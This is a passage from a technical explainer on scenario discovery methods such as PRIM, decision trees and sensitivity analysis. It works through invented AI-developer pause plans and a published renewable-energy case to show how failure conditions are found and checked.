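Halving the error takes four times as many runs. This is manageable for a simple AI model that takes a second per run, since 10,000 runs would take less than three hours. For slow models, Arzamasov suggests training a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, on as many runs as the analyst has time for. The forest then predicts success or failure for a much larger set of futures, and PRIM searches those. In tests on a simulated electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number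 of runs needed by 75 percent on average. Any mistakes the forest makes will carry over into the final box, so it is worth running the real model on some futures near the box's edges. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes methods that add runs near the edges to make the result more certain.

### Coverage, density and ease of interpretation

Analysts judge a failure box by two numbers:

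coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures in the sample

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

If a sample contains 40 failures, and a box holds 30 futures of which 24 are failures, the box has a coverage of 60 percent (24 of 40) and a density of 80 percent (24 of 30). Machine learning researchers call these measures recall and precision.

If coverage is low, a developer that guards against the conditions in the box will still meet many failures outside it. If density is low, the developer will often take precautions, such as pausing, in futures where the original plan would have worked.

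Raising coverage usually lowers density, and vice versa. A box that includes every future has a coverage of 100 percent, but its density is only the failure rate of the whole sample. A box drawn tightly around a single failure has a density of 100 percent but almost no coverage.

The third criterion, ease of interpretation, has no agreed formula. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) lists several substitute measures, including the number of boxes and the number of factors each box restricts. It cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each restricting two or three factors. This limit seems sensible for AI plans, since the people who have to approve a pause must be able to remember and debate the conditions.

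### PRIM step by step

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) in 1999 as a way to find regions of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. In scenario discovery that quantity is the 1 or 0 for failure, so its average inside a box is the density. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. For each factor, consider removing a thin slice from the top of its range or from the bottom, usually 5 or 10 percent of the futures still in the box.
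3. Calculate the density that each removal would leave, and make the removal that raises it most. This is called a peel.
4. Record the new box's coverage and density, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the box contains only some minimum number of futures.
5. Choose one box from the recorded series.
6. Try adding thin slices back at each edge, and keep any that do not lower the density. This is called pasting.
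7. Set aside all the futures in the chosen box and search the rest for another box.

The method is "patient" because each peel removes little data, so one poor early choice does limited damage. After four peels of 10 percent, 66 percent of the futures remain, compared with 6 percent if an algorithm cut the data in half each time.

Pasting is useful because a slice that looks safe early in the search may turn out to be full of failures once the search has restricted another factor. Arzamasov found that skipping pasting made little difference in his tests, and many studies leave it out.

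Choosing peels by density alone works badly if some factors are switches, such as the choice between two models of how AI research speeds up, because removing one setting of a switch can remove half the futures at once. Suppose 300 of 1,000 futures fail, a density of 30 percent. Removing one setting leaves 500 futures with 190 failures, or 38 percent. Removing the bottom 5 percent of a numerical factor leaves 950 futures with 295 failures, or 31 percent. Choosing by density alone removes the switch setting and loses 110 failures, while trimming the numerical factor would lose only five.

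Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides the gain in density by the number of futures removed. Here the switch gains 0.016 percentage points per future and the numerical slice gains 0.021, so PRIM would remove the slice. They also tested a more lenient rule, which multiplies that result by the number of futures left in the box. On the European energy data, which mixed switches with numerical factors, both rules produced boxes with better coverage and density than the simple rule did. On two datasets without switches, the choice of rule made little difference. They therefore recommend using one of the lenient rules by default.

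### The schedule plan's failures

The search starts with all 64 invented futures. The schedule plan fails in 28 of them, so the starting density is 44 percent and the starting coverage is 100 percent. Each factor has only four values, so the thinnest slice the search can remove is one value, which holds a quarter of the futures. The table shows every possible first peel.

| Value removed | Futures left | Failures left | Density |
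|---|---|---|---|
| J = 5 | 48 | 28 | 58% |
| J = 40 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| D = 30 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| D = 120 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| L = 3, or L = 12 | 48 | 21 | 44% |

PRIM first removes J = 5, which doesn't reduce coverage because the plan never fails when models improve by only 5 points at a time. The best second peel removes J = 10 and leaves 32 futures, 24 of them failures. The box is now "J at least 20", with a density of 75 percent and a coverage of 86 percent. The four failures outside the box all have J = 10 and D = 30, and the eight successes inside it all have J = 20 and a danger level of 90 or 120.

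The best third peel removes J = 20. It leaves only J = 40, where all 16 remaining futures fail, but lowers coverage to 57 percent. Removing D = 120 instead would have raised density less, to 83 percent, and kept 71 percent of the failures.

| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 64 | 28 | 44% | 100% |
| J at least 10 | 48 | 28 | 58% | 100% |
| J at least 20 | 32 | 24 | 75% | 86% |
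| J at least 20 and D at most 90 | 24 | 20 | 83% | 71% |
| J = 40 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 57% |
| J at least 20 and D at most 60 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 57% |

The last two boxes have identical scores but describe different dangers. The box "J = 40" covers only very large jumps. It leaves out the failures at jumps of 20 points, which happen when the ability appears at level 60 or below, so a planner who saw only this box might think that jumps of 20 points were safe. The box "J at least 20 and D at most 60" covers fairly large jumps combined with a low danger level. With jumps of 40 points, the plan fails even when the ability appears at 120, so a planner who saw only this box might wrongly think that a high danger level protected the plan.

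The software's choice between them can be arbitrary. Under Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's most lenient rule, removing J = 20 at the third peel scores 25 points × 16 ÷ 16, or 25. Removing D = 120 scores 8⅓ points × 24 ÷ 8, which is also 25. If the program breaks the tie by removing J = 20, the search ends at "J = 40". If it removes D = 120 instead, the next peel removes D = 90 and the search ends at "J at least 20 and D at most 60".

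An analyst should therefore look at several boxes, not only the last one. In the method Lempert describes in slides posted by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), the algorithms report many boxes with different mixes of coverage, density and interpretability, and policymakers and analysts choose the ones that suit their decision.

Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, warns that PRIM doesn't explore all the possible trade-offs and can stop at a box that is only the best in its neighbourhood. One remedy is to run PRIM separately on every subset of the important factors and discard any box that another box matches or beats on every criterion. In the invented example, a search restricting only D can reach 75 percent density by keeping D = 30, but with 43 percent coverage. A search restricting only J reaches the same density with 86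 percent coverage. This is good evidence that J is the factor that most affects whether the plan fails, at least over these ranges.

"J at least 20" is probably the best box for a planner who wants one simple warning, because it restricts only one factor and misses only four failures. But a planner who can't accept any harmful release should care more about those four missed failures than about the eight successes the box wrongly includes.

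A second search finds the remaining four failures. It covers only the 32 futures with J below 20, and PRIM soon isolates "J = 10 and D = 30", where all four futures fail. Together, the two boxes cover every failure with a density of 28/36, or 78 percent. Starting from "J = 40" gives a better pair, because the second search can then find "J of 10 or 20, and D at most 60", which contains the other 12 failures and four successes. This pair also covers every failure, with a density of 28/32, or 88 percent.

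The example can also illustrate pasting. Suppose the search had removed D = 120 and then J = 20, leaving the box "J = 40 and D at most 90", which contains 12 futures that all fail. Adding D = 120 back brings in four more futures, which also fail. Density stays at 100 percent, coverage rises from 43 to 57 percent, and the box becomes simpler because it no longer restricts D.

No box restricts the rival lag L, as it should be, because the lag has no effect on this plan. The plan fails in seven of the 16 futures at each of the four lag values, so removing one value never changes the density of failures. In a random sample, the four groups would differ slightly by chance, and PRIM might peel one of them.

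### Decision trees

The main alternative to PRIM is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It splits all the futures into two groups at the value of one factor that best separates failures from successes, then splits each group again in the same way. It judges each split by the Gini impurity of the resulting groups, which measures how mixed they are. If a share p of a group fails, its impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all or none of the futures fail and 0.5 when half of them do.

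For the schedule plan, CART first separates J = 40 from the smaller jumps, which lowers the average impurity from 0.49 to 0.28. It then splits the smaller jumps by danger level. These two splits produce three groups:

- J = 40, where all 16 futures fail
- J at most 20 and D at least 90, where none of the 24 futures fails
- J at most 20 and D at most 60, where 12 of the 24 futures fail

Three more splits sort all 64 futures correctly, into three boxes of failures and three of successes, but six boxes are harder to explain than one.

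A tree shows where a plan is safe as well as where it fails, and it needs no decisions from the analyst along the way. PRIM requires more judgement, which helps when the parties want to discuss the trade-off between coverage and density. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that CART often does better on both, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. According to Arzamasov, CART's boxes can also change a lot from one sample of the same model to another, as can PRIM's when there are few runs.

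Trees are convenient when a plan can have more than two kinds of result. An AI plan might lead to the release of a dangerous model, avoid harm but delay useful models by years, or do well on both counts. CART can sort futures into all three groups at once, whereas standard PRIM needs a separate search for each and may return overlapping boxes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared CART, repeated PRIM searches and a version of PRIM that uses Gini impurity on 286 runs with five kinds of result. They found that none was clearly best, and suggest using all three and combining the results. This seems like good advice, since each method is quick to run.

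### The cost of a renewable-energy requirement

The best-known worked example is in *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2010 paper by Bryant and Lempert. They examined when a policy requiring the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025 would be unacceptably expensive. They used an existing simulation model and varied nine uncertain factors across a Latin hypercube sample of 882 futures. The policy failed in 89 of them, or 10 percent.

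Bryant shared the data, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis with newer software. Its numbers differ slightly from those in the 2010 paper, partly because the two programs break ties differently, but the conclusions are the same. With peels of 10 percent, the search ended at a box of 45 futures, all of them failures. The box restricted six factors and covered only 51 percent of the failures.

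Following the original study, the tutorial chose an earlier box in the series, which restricts four factors.

| Factor | Range tested | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | 450 to 756 million tons |
| Response of transport demand to price (elasticity) | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.20 |
| Backstop price of biomass | $90 to $200 a ton | $150 to $200 a ton |
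| Biofuel production cost | $67 to $134 a unit | $73 to $134 a unit |

The backstop price is roughly what further biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. At an elasticity of −0.42, a 10 percent price rise cuts demand by about 4 percent, so the box contains the futures in which travellers cut back least. The tutorial dropped the restriction on production cost because it excludes only about the lowest tenth of the range and had little support in a significance test.

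| Box | Factors restricted | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Four-factor box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Without production cost | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Last box in the series | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

Dropping the fourth factor added eight futures to the box, and only one of them was a failure. The density, or share of futures in the box that are failures, fell by 5 percentage points, but the description became much easier to use. The requirement tends to be too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, further biomass is expensive and travellers don't cut back much as prices rise. None of these three conditions is extreme, since each covers between 37 and 56 percent of the values tested. They occur together in about a tenth of the futures, and in those futures the policy fails seven times as often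 as in the whole sample.

The remaining 787 futures contained 21 failures, and a second search found no box for them that met the required density of 80 percent. The best one reached 35 percent. (The tutorial describes the 80 percent as a minimum for coverage, but it must apply to density, because the first box passed with a coverage of 51 percent.) Nearly a quarter of the failures therefore have no simple explanation, but outside the chosen box the policy fails in fewer than 3 percent of futures.

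The tutorial also ran CART on the same data and got eight boxes. The best one restricted only the demand response and the backstop price, and had a density of 64 percent and a coverage of 61 percent. Adding the next best box raises the coverage to 83 percent and lowers the density to 57 percent. CART never used the supply of cheap biomass, which is one of PRIM's three factors. Three of its boxes, which hold 618 of the 882 futures, contain no failures at all. Someone who supports the requirement might find these three more useful than the failure box, because they describe conditions, covering 70 percent of the sample, under which the policy looks safe.

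Judging by this case, a planner studying an AI plan could expect to find a box with two or three factors that explains perhaps three quarters of the failures, and some other failures that follow no pattern. The boxes in the invented example are perfect only because the example has so few factors and values.

### Software

Free software exists for every step of the search. The Exploratory Modeling Workbench, a Python package (Kwakkel, 2017), can sample the uncertain factors, run a model and search the results with PRIM or CART. Its version of PRIM is the most widely used, according to ter Horst and colleagues. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) introduced sdtoolkit, a package for R. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, sdtoolkit doesn't handle switches and other categorical factors, so the Python package is a better choice for models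 of AI development that include them. Two other free packages, OpenMORDM for R and Rhodium for Python, support the wider process of Robust Decision Making.

The search needs very little programming. In the EMA Workbench tutorial, the user loads a file of results, sets the peel size and asks for a box. The program plots coverage against density for every box in the series. The user can inspect any of them, remove a factor from it and ask for a second box. The schedule plan's results would fit in a file with 64 rows and four columns, one each for J, D, L and whether the plan failed.

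When policymakers are in the room, ter Horst and colleagues say, an algorithm should finish within seconds, or perhaps tens of seconds, so that people can change the definition of failure or question a box and see the new result while they are still discussing it. They also tested a newer kind of decision tree that can cut at an angle across several factors, and found that it did no better than PRIM and CART, so an analyst probably loses little by starting with these standard tools.

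## Checking that the failure conditions are real

PRIM, the usual search algorithm, will find a box in almost any table of results. High coverage and density show that the box describes the futures the analyst ran, but not that it would describe other futures or that the model contains whatever would make the plan fail in reality.

### Patterns that arise by chance

PRIM compares so many slices that some of its removals will look good by luck. Suppose a model has 20 factors that have no effect on the plan. Each factor has a top and a bottom slice, which makes 40 candidates. If each candidate has a 5 percent chance of looking meaningful by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent.

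Bryant found that existing software gave users no way to judge whether a restriction was significant, so he built two tests into his package sdtoolkit. One is a resampling test, which by default reruns PRIM on ten random subsamples of the data and reports how often each factor reappears in the box.

The other test gives each restriction a quasi-p-value. The program removes that restriction from the box, which lets some futures back in, and calculates the density of the larger box. It then calculates how often the same number of futures, drawn at random from the larger box, would include at least as many failures as the original box does.

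EMA Workbench applies both tests to the study of the American renewable-energy requirement. In ten resamples, the supply of cheap biomass, the response of transport demand and the backstop price appeared every time, and biofuel production cost appeared nine times. Of the other five factors, two appeared twice each and three never appeared.

The quasi-p-values for the first three factors were below 0.00001, but the value for production cost was 0.157. The box had 67 failures among its 87 futures, and removing the production cost restriction lowered its density to 72 percent. If each of the 87 futures had a 72 percent chance of failing, 67 or more would fail about 16 percent of the time.

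So production cost passed one test and failed the other, probably because all the subsamples come from the same 882 runs, and a chance pattern in the full set will show up in most of them. Resampling is therefore better at exposing an unstable factor than at confirming a stable one. Ten subsamples are also very few. A factor that PRIM would pick 70 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of appearing in at least nine out of ten. Running 100 takes little extra computation, because they reuse the existing simulations.

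These p-values are called "quasi" because an ordinary p-value assumes that somebody chose the restriction before seeing the data, whereas PRIM used the data to choose one that raised the density. This makes the values look more significant than they are, so a value of 0.03 is suspect, though one of 0.00001 probably isn't.

The most direct check is to run a few hundred new futures and recalculate the box's coverage and density on those alone. If density falls from 80 to 60 percent, the search was partly fitting noise. Ter Horst and colleagues propose testing algorithms by adding columns of random numbers until the data have up to 30 factors, and an analyst can do the same with a real study. If PRIM restricts one of the random columns, the other restrictions of similar strength are doubtful too. In the invented example, the rival lag already works like such a column.

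Analysts can also change the search so that it depends less on luck. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, ran PRIM many times, each time on a random selection of the factors, and combined the results. On three published cases, the combined version held up better on new data than ordinary PRIM and overfitted less.

### Diagonal boundaries

The schedule plan fails exactly when 3J is at least D, where J is the capability jump and D is the danger level. On a graph of J against D, the failures lie on one side of a sloping line. A box has only horizontal and vertical sides, so no single box can contain all the failures and nothing else. That is why every peel after the first raised density but lowered coverage.

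A plot of the failures usually makes this problem obvious. Another sign is that the algorithm uses several boxes, arranged like steps, to describe one region, as the decision tree did when it needed three boxes for the schedule plan's failures.

The simplest remedy is to combine the two factors into one. In the example, the arrival time in months is D/J, rounded up to a whole number, times six. The condition "the ability arrives within 18 months" contains all 28 failures and none of the 36 successes, so its coverage and density are both 100 percent.

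The safeguards are ready at month 24 and models come out every six months, so the condition gets its perfect score largely by repeating the definition of failure. The developer also can't tell from it whether to worry about large jumps or a low danger level. It seems best to report both the combined factor, which shows how the plan fails, and the box on J and D, which shows what could cause the failure.

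If nobody can think of a meaningful combination, an algorithm can look for one. *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of PRIM that first rotates the axes of the graph. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the direction in which the failing futures are most spread out, and PRIM then searches for an ordinary box along the new axes.

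For the schedule plan's failures, this calculation gives a new axis equal to 0.97 × J − 0.22 × D. Every failure scores above 3 and every success scores below 0, so a single cut separates them. But the rule is hard to explain to a minister or a company board, and it is wrong about some futures that fall between the original 64. For example, if J is 35 and D is 120, the score is about 7.5, which implies failure, but the third model reaches only 105 and the plan succeeds. Errors like this are another reason to test on new runs.

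Rotated PRIM turns the axes once for the whole dataset, so it can't follow a boundary that changes direction. According to ter Horst and colleagues, it also struggles with switches and other categorical factors.

Logistic regression gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into an estimated chance of failure between 0 and 1. The line where that chance is 50 percent can slope in any direction. The resulting formula is harder to remember than two ranges, but the sign of each weight shows whether the factor raises or lowers the chance of failure. The estimate applies to the sample of futures, not the real world. On the invented example, the usual fitting procedure would never settle on final weights, because a straight line perfectly separates the failures from the successes and a steeper curve always fits better.

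Boosted trees can also follow curved boundaries. The method builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and adds up their predictions. Reed Group's *Intro to Scenario Discovery*, a training page, teaches both this method and logistic regression. Hundreds of trees are too many to read, so analysts usually map the predictions for two factors at a time. Boosted trees may be most useful as a check, because if they predict new futures much better than the box does, the box is missing something.

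### What published comparisons found

Ter Horst and colleagues compared PRIM, CART and an oblique tree, which cuts at an angle. They tested them on two invented shapes so that they knew the right answer. One was a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, and the other was a barbell, two circles joined by a bar. For each shape they generated 10,000 points and blurred the edges to imitate a realistic model.

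| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | Oblique tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Oblique tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |
| Barbell | Oblique tree with more splits | 3 | 83% | 83% |

The oblique tree did only slightly better than PRIM on the rectangle, where it should have had a large advantage. It chooses one cut at a time from a limited set of directions, and it never found the shape's four lines. On the barbell, its single region needed four inequalities, each mixing both factors, and the version with three regions needed seven. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice.

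That conclusion rests on two shapes with two factors each, and the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand from the series the algorithm produced. They did not test rotated PRIM or logistic regression, and they say the benefits and drawbacks of logistic regression compared with PRIM are unclear. The four earlier comparisons they found each used different test cases, often designed with a particular algorithm in mind. Dalal and colleagues, for example, deliberately used ten datasets that didn't line up with the axes, which is the problem that rotation solves. Results from different studies therefore can't be put in one ranking.

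These results suggest that changing the algorithm usually moves coverage or density by about ten percentage points. The choice of futures can change the results by at least as much.

### The chosen ranges

If the analyst decides that jumps of 80 points are possible and adds J = 80 to the invented example, the number of futures rises from 64 to 80. The first or second model already has the dangerous ability in all 16 new futures, so the schedule plan fails in each of them. The share of futures in which it fails rises from 28 of 64 (44 percent) to 44 of 80 (55 percent), though nothing in the world has changed. If the analyst adds J = 2 instead, the plan succeeds in all 16 new futures and the share falls to 35 percent.

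| Values of J | Futures | Failures | Share that fail | Coverage of "J at least 20" | Density of "J at least 20" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 40 | 64 | 28 | 44% | 86% | 75% |
| The same and 80 | 80 | 44 | 55% | 91% | 83% |
| The same and 2 | 80 | 28 | 35% | 86% | 75% |

As with the water agency's plan, the share of futures in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail, and anyone who wants the plan to look safe can lower that share by adding harmless cases. Coverage and density also depend on the ranges tested. Adding J = 80 improved both scores for the box "J at least 20", although the box explained the original 64 futures no better than before.

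In all three rows, the plan fails when 3J is at least D. This suggests repeating the search with narrower and wider ranges to see whether the edges of the box stay in about the same place. An edge that moves whenever the range moves is partly a product of the range. The analyst should also note any side of a box that lies at the end of a range, because the study has no results beyond it.

Very wide ranges can make failures hard to find. If a plan fails only in a fixed region of two factors, doubling both ranges cuts the share of failing futures to a quarter, so a sample of the same size would have about 20 failures instead of 80. *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery* (van Droffelaar, 2020) proposes choosing each new future based on previous results, so that the runs concentrate where the plan fails. This makes the share of failures in the sample even less meaningful than usual.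 The method can also miss failure regions. In a test with 50 factors and two separate failure regions, a simple version found only one of the regions.

### Factors that move together

The invented example combines every J with every D, but the two may be related. A new training method that suits a dangerous ability especially well might produce large jumps and also make that ability appear at a lower general level. Another method might improve general skills much faster than dangerous ones, so that large jumps would go with high danger levels.

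Suppose jumps of 20 or 40 points occur only with danger levels of 30 or 60, and smaller jumps only with levels of 90 or 120. This rules out half the futures. In the opposite case, large jumps occur only with the high danger levels and small jumps only with the low ones.

| Relation between J and D | Futures | Failures | Coverage of "J at least 20" | Density of "J at least 20" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
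| None | 64 | 28 | 86% | 75% |
| Large jumps with low danger levels | 32 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Large jumps with high danger levels | 32 | 12 | 67% | 50% |

The same box is perfect under one relation and poor under the other. In the perfect case, "D at most 60" is also perfect, so the data can't show whether the developer should watch the size of the jumps or the danger level, and PRIM will pick one arbitrarily. This problem typically shows up as two boxes that use different factors but score the same. In a resampling test, one factor may also appear in about half the subsamples and the other in the rest.

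If the analyst knows the common cause, the best remedy is to sample it and calculate the factors from it, as with the arrival times of several abilities. Often nobody knows how strongly the factors are related, in which case the analyst can run the plan with the factors unrelated, moving together, and moving in opposite directions, and trust a condition only if it holds in all three runs. Someone who knows the subject should also check whether a few of the failing futures in the box could happen, because a box full of impossible futures is useless even if it scores well.

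### Causes the model leaves out

A model can pass all these checks and still leave out what makes the plan fail. The invented example doesn't include theft of the AI model, so searching its 64 futures can't identify theft as a danger.

One check is to run the plan under a second model structure. Suppose each jump is twice as large as the last, as might happen if AI systems did more and more of the research. The third model is then at 7J instead of 3J, and the schedule plan fails in 44 of the 64 futures. It now fails even with a first jump of 5 points when D is 30, because the third model reaches 35. The box "J at least 20" has a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 73 percent. Jumps of 20 points or more are therefore dangerous under both structures, but a first jump of 5 points is not always safe under the second.

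Climate economists have done this on a much larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 model structures from published work on the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each structure, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 structures. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that does best on average if every structure is equally likely.

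In their analysis, the largest regrets came mostly from model structures in which warming slows economic growth permanently, instead of reducing output only in the year of the damage. An analyst who used a single model without that feature would have missed the main reason for cutting emissions quickly.

Finding causes that nobody has thought of requires a different method. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI is that analysts can't list the possible events, let alone give them probabilities. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. It cites as a precedent the US terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive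 car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta.

They support the idea with a mathematical model, and we don't yet know how well the process would work for AI. But the first half of the process is easy to copy. People who haven't seen the list of uncertain factors can imagine that the plan has failed and write accounts of how. The analyst can then add each new cause to their own model or report that the model omits it.

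### Comparing the box with a sensitivity analysis

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each factor contributes to the variation in a model's results when all the factors vary at once. The most common measures are Sobol indices. With Y as the result (here 1 for failure and 0 for success) and X as one factor, the first-order index is

Var(average of Y for each value of X) ÷ Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variation that a factor explains by itself. The total index adds the share it explains only in combination with other factors.

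In the invented example, the schedule plan fails in 0, 25, 50 and 100 percent of futures as J rises from 5 to 40. Those failure rates give J a first-order index of 56 percent. D has a first-order index of 17 percent, and the remaining 27 percent of the variance comes from J and D in combination. The total indices are 83 percent for J, 44 percent for D and zero for the rival lag.

These numbers are a useful check on a box because they come from a different calculation. If a factor has a high total index but no box restricts it, the search probably missed something. If a box restricts a factor whose total index is close to zero, the restriction is probably an accident. The indices can also show whether a choice between two model structures matters. When the constant-jump and doubling-jump models are combined into one set of 128 futures, the switch between them has a first-order index of 6 percent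 and a total index of 25 percent, so the choice matters, but mainly for particular values of J and D.

Sobol indices can't replace the box, because they don't show which values of a factor are dangerous. They also share some of its weaknesses. The standard version assumes that the factors vary independently. The indices depend on the ranges chosen for the factors. For example, adding J = 80 raises the first-order index of J from 56 to 65 percent. They can't measure a factor that isn't in the model.

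### What to demand from a study

A reader should expect a study that claims to have found a plan's weak points to provide:

- the range of every uncertain factor, the reason for it, and the definition of failure
- coverage and density together, with an account of the failures outside the box
- both scores again on new futures that the search did not use
- a quasi-p-value and a resampling result for each restriction
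- a plot of successes and failures on the main factors, so that a diagonal boundary is visible
- the box again with wider and narrower ranges, and no share of futures presented as a probability
- a statement of which factors could move together, and results with and without that relation
- results from a second model structure, preferably one written by somebody who disagrees with the first
- a list of known causes of failure that the model leaves out

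## How changing the plan changes what makes it fail

A failure box applies only to the plan that produced it. In the invented example, the schedule plan fails mostly when the capability jump J is at least 20, and the rival lag L makes no difference. A developer who reads that result might switch to a plan that copes better with large jumps. When the analyst runs such a plan through the same 64 futures, whether it fails depends almost entirely on the rival lag and barely on large jumps.

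### The trigger plan

Under the trigger plan, the developer tests every new model and stops development when one scores 20 or more. The test is perfect, so a model's score equals its level. The developer then spends eight months building safeguards before resuming. The plan fails if the model that triggers the stop already has the dangerous ability, or if the rival catches up during the stop, which happens when L is under eight months.

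The developer overshoots the trigger of 20 only when models improve in jumps (J) of 40 points. If J is 5, 10 or 20, the fourth, second or first model, respectively, scores exactly 20, which is safe because the lowest danger level (D) is 30. If J is 40, the first model scores 40 and has the ability only if D is 30. That combination occurs with each of the four rival lags, so it accounts for four futures.

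A close rival causes many more failures. The trigger plan fails in the 32 of 64 futures where L is 3 or 6 months, and in the four overshooting futures. Two futures are in both groups, so the plan fails in 34 in total.

| Failure box | Schedule plan: coverage | Schedule plan: density | Trigger plan: coverage | Trigger plan: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J at least 20 | 86% | 75% | 53% | 56% |
| L at most 6 | 50% | 44% | 94% | 100% |

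The trigger plan fails in 53 percent of all 64 futures, so a box with a density of 56 percent is almost uninformative. The condition "L at most 6" is equally uninformative for the schedule plan. Both halves of the table use the same futures.

The trigger plan fails in 34 futures and the schedule plan in 28, but a count of futures isn't a probability. The trigger plan works in 12 futures where the schedule plan fails, all with a rival at least nine months behind. It fails in 18 where the schedule plan works, all with a rival at most six months behind. The trigger plan is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks a close rival is much less likely than an early dangerous ability.

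Some of those 18 are failures only by a strict definition. If J is 5, D is 120 and L is 3, the developer loses its lead when the rival draws level in month 27, but no model would have the dangerous ability until month 144. An analyst can identify such cases by recording why the plan failed in each future as well as whether it did.

### Shortening the stop and raising the trigger

If the developer does some of the safeguards work in advance, so that only five months of it remain when the trigger trips, a rival six months behind can no longer catch up. The failures drop from 34 to 19. The box "L = 3" contains 16 of them, with a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 84 percent. The other three failures all have J = 40 and D = 30.

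The edge of the box moved because the developer changed the length of the stop. It would move the other way if the safeguards ran late. If the original eight-month stop overran by two months, a rival nine months behind would catch up too, and the plan would fail in 49 futures. The time needed to build safeguards should therefore be counted among this plan's uncertain factors, although it isn't one of the three in the example. Changing a plan can add uncertain factors as well as change which ones matter.

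The developer may also want a higher trigger. In 48 of the 64 futures the ability doesn't appear below 60, and a stop at 20 can look premature. With a trigger of 50 and the five-month stop, these are the models that trip it:

| Capability jump | Model that trips the trigger | Its level | Danger levels at which it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| J = 5 | Tenth | 50 | 30 |
| J = 10 | Fifth | 50 | 30 |
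| J = 20 | Third | 60 | 30 and 60 |
| J = 40 | Second | 80 | 30 and 60 |

The trigger now comes too late in six of the 16 combinations of J and D, or 24 futures. The plan also fails in all 16 futures with L = 3. Six futures are in both groups, so the total is again 34. The boxes are different, though. "D = 30" and "L = 3" each contain 16 failures, with four in both, so together they cover 28 of the 34. The other six have D = 60 and a jump of at least 20 points.

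| Plan | Failures | Main failure boxes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 28 | J at least 20 | 86% |
| Trigger at 20, eight-month stop | 34 | L at most 6 | 94% |
| Trigger at 20, five-month stop | 19 | L = 3 | 84% |
| Trigger at 50, five-month stop | 34 | D = 30, or L = 3 | 82% |

A developer with the eight-month stop should spend its effort finding out how close the rival is. A developer with the trigger at 50 also needs to know how low the danger level might be, which hardly mattered when the trigger was 20.

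All four plans fail in the same ten futures. In seven of these, the rival is three months behind and the ability arrives before month 24. In the other three, J = 40, D = 30 and the rival is further behind. To avoid failure in these ten futures, the developer would need a different kind of plan.

### Factors that the plan itself changes

So far the developer's choice of plan has left the values of J, D and L alone. Real plans change some of them.

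If the developer also tested each model halfway through its six months of development, every step would be half as large, assuming capability grew evenly between tests. With J = 40, the developer would see a score of 20 in month 3 and stop in time. This removes the overshooting failures from the trigger plan, but there were few of them. Failures fall only from 34 to 32 with the eight-month stop and from 19 to 16 with the five-month stop. With the trigger at 50, they fall from 34 to 31, and more tests can't prevent the failures at D = 30 because the trigger is above the danger level.

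A pause also makes the next jump larger, because chips keep arriving while the models aren't improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that AI computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. After an eight-month pause, research would be 2^(8/12), or about 1.6, times as fast as before. A developer used to jumps of 20 points could expect its next one to be about 32 points, which makes it easier to overshoot a second trigger set for a later ability.

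The rival may react too. The trigger plan's 34 failures assume that the rival carries on at its old speed. If it stopped whenever the developer stopped, the plan would fail only in the four overshooting futures. If it responded by working 50% faster, it would close a nine-month lag in six months, and the plan would fail in 49 futures. The same plan can therefore fail in anywhere from 4 to 49 futures depending on the rival's reaction, which the developer doesn't control but may well influence.

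### Gan's equations

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts growing compute and a chasing rival into one small model. He wants to know how long an agreement to pause, such as the one in Plan A, could last. (Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and wrote the simulation code, and he checked the output.)

The model follows a leading country through a takeoff. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

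dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

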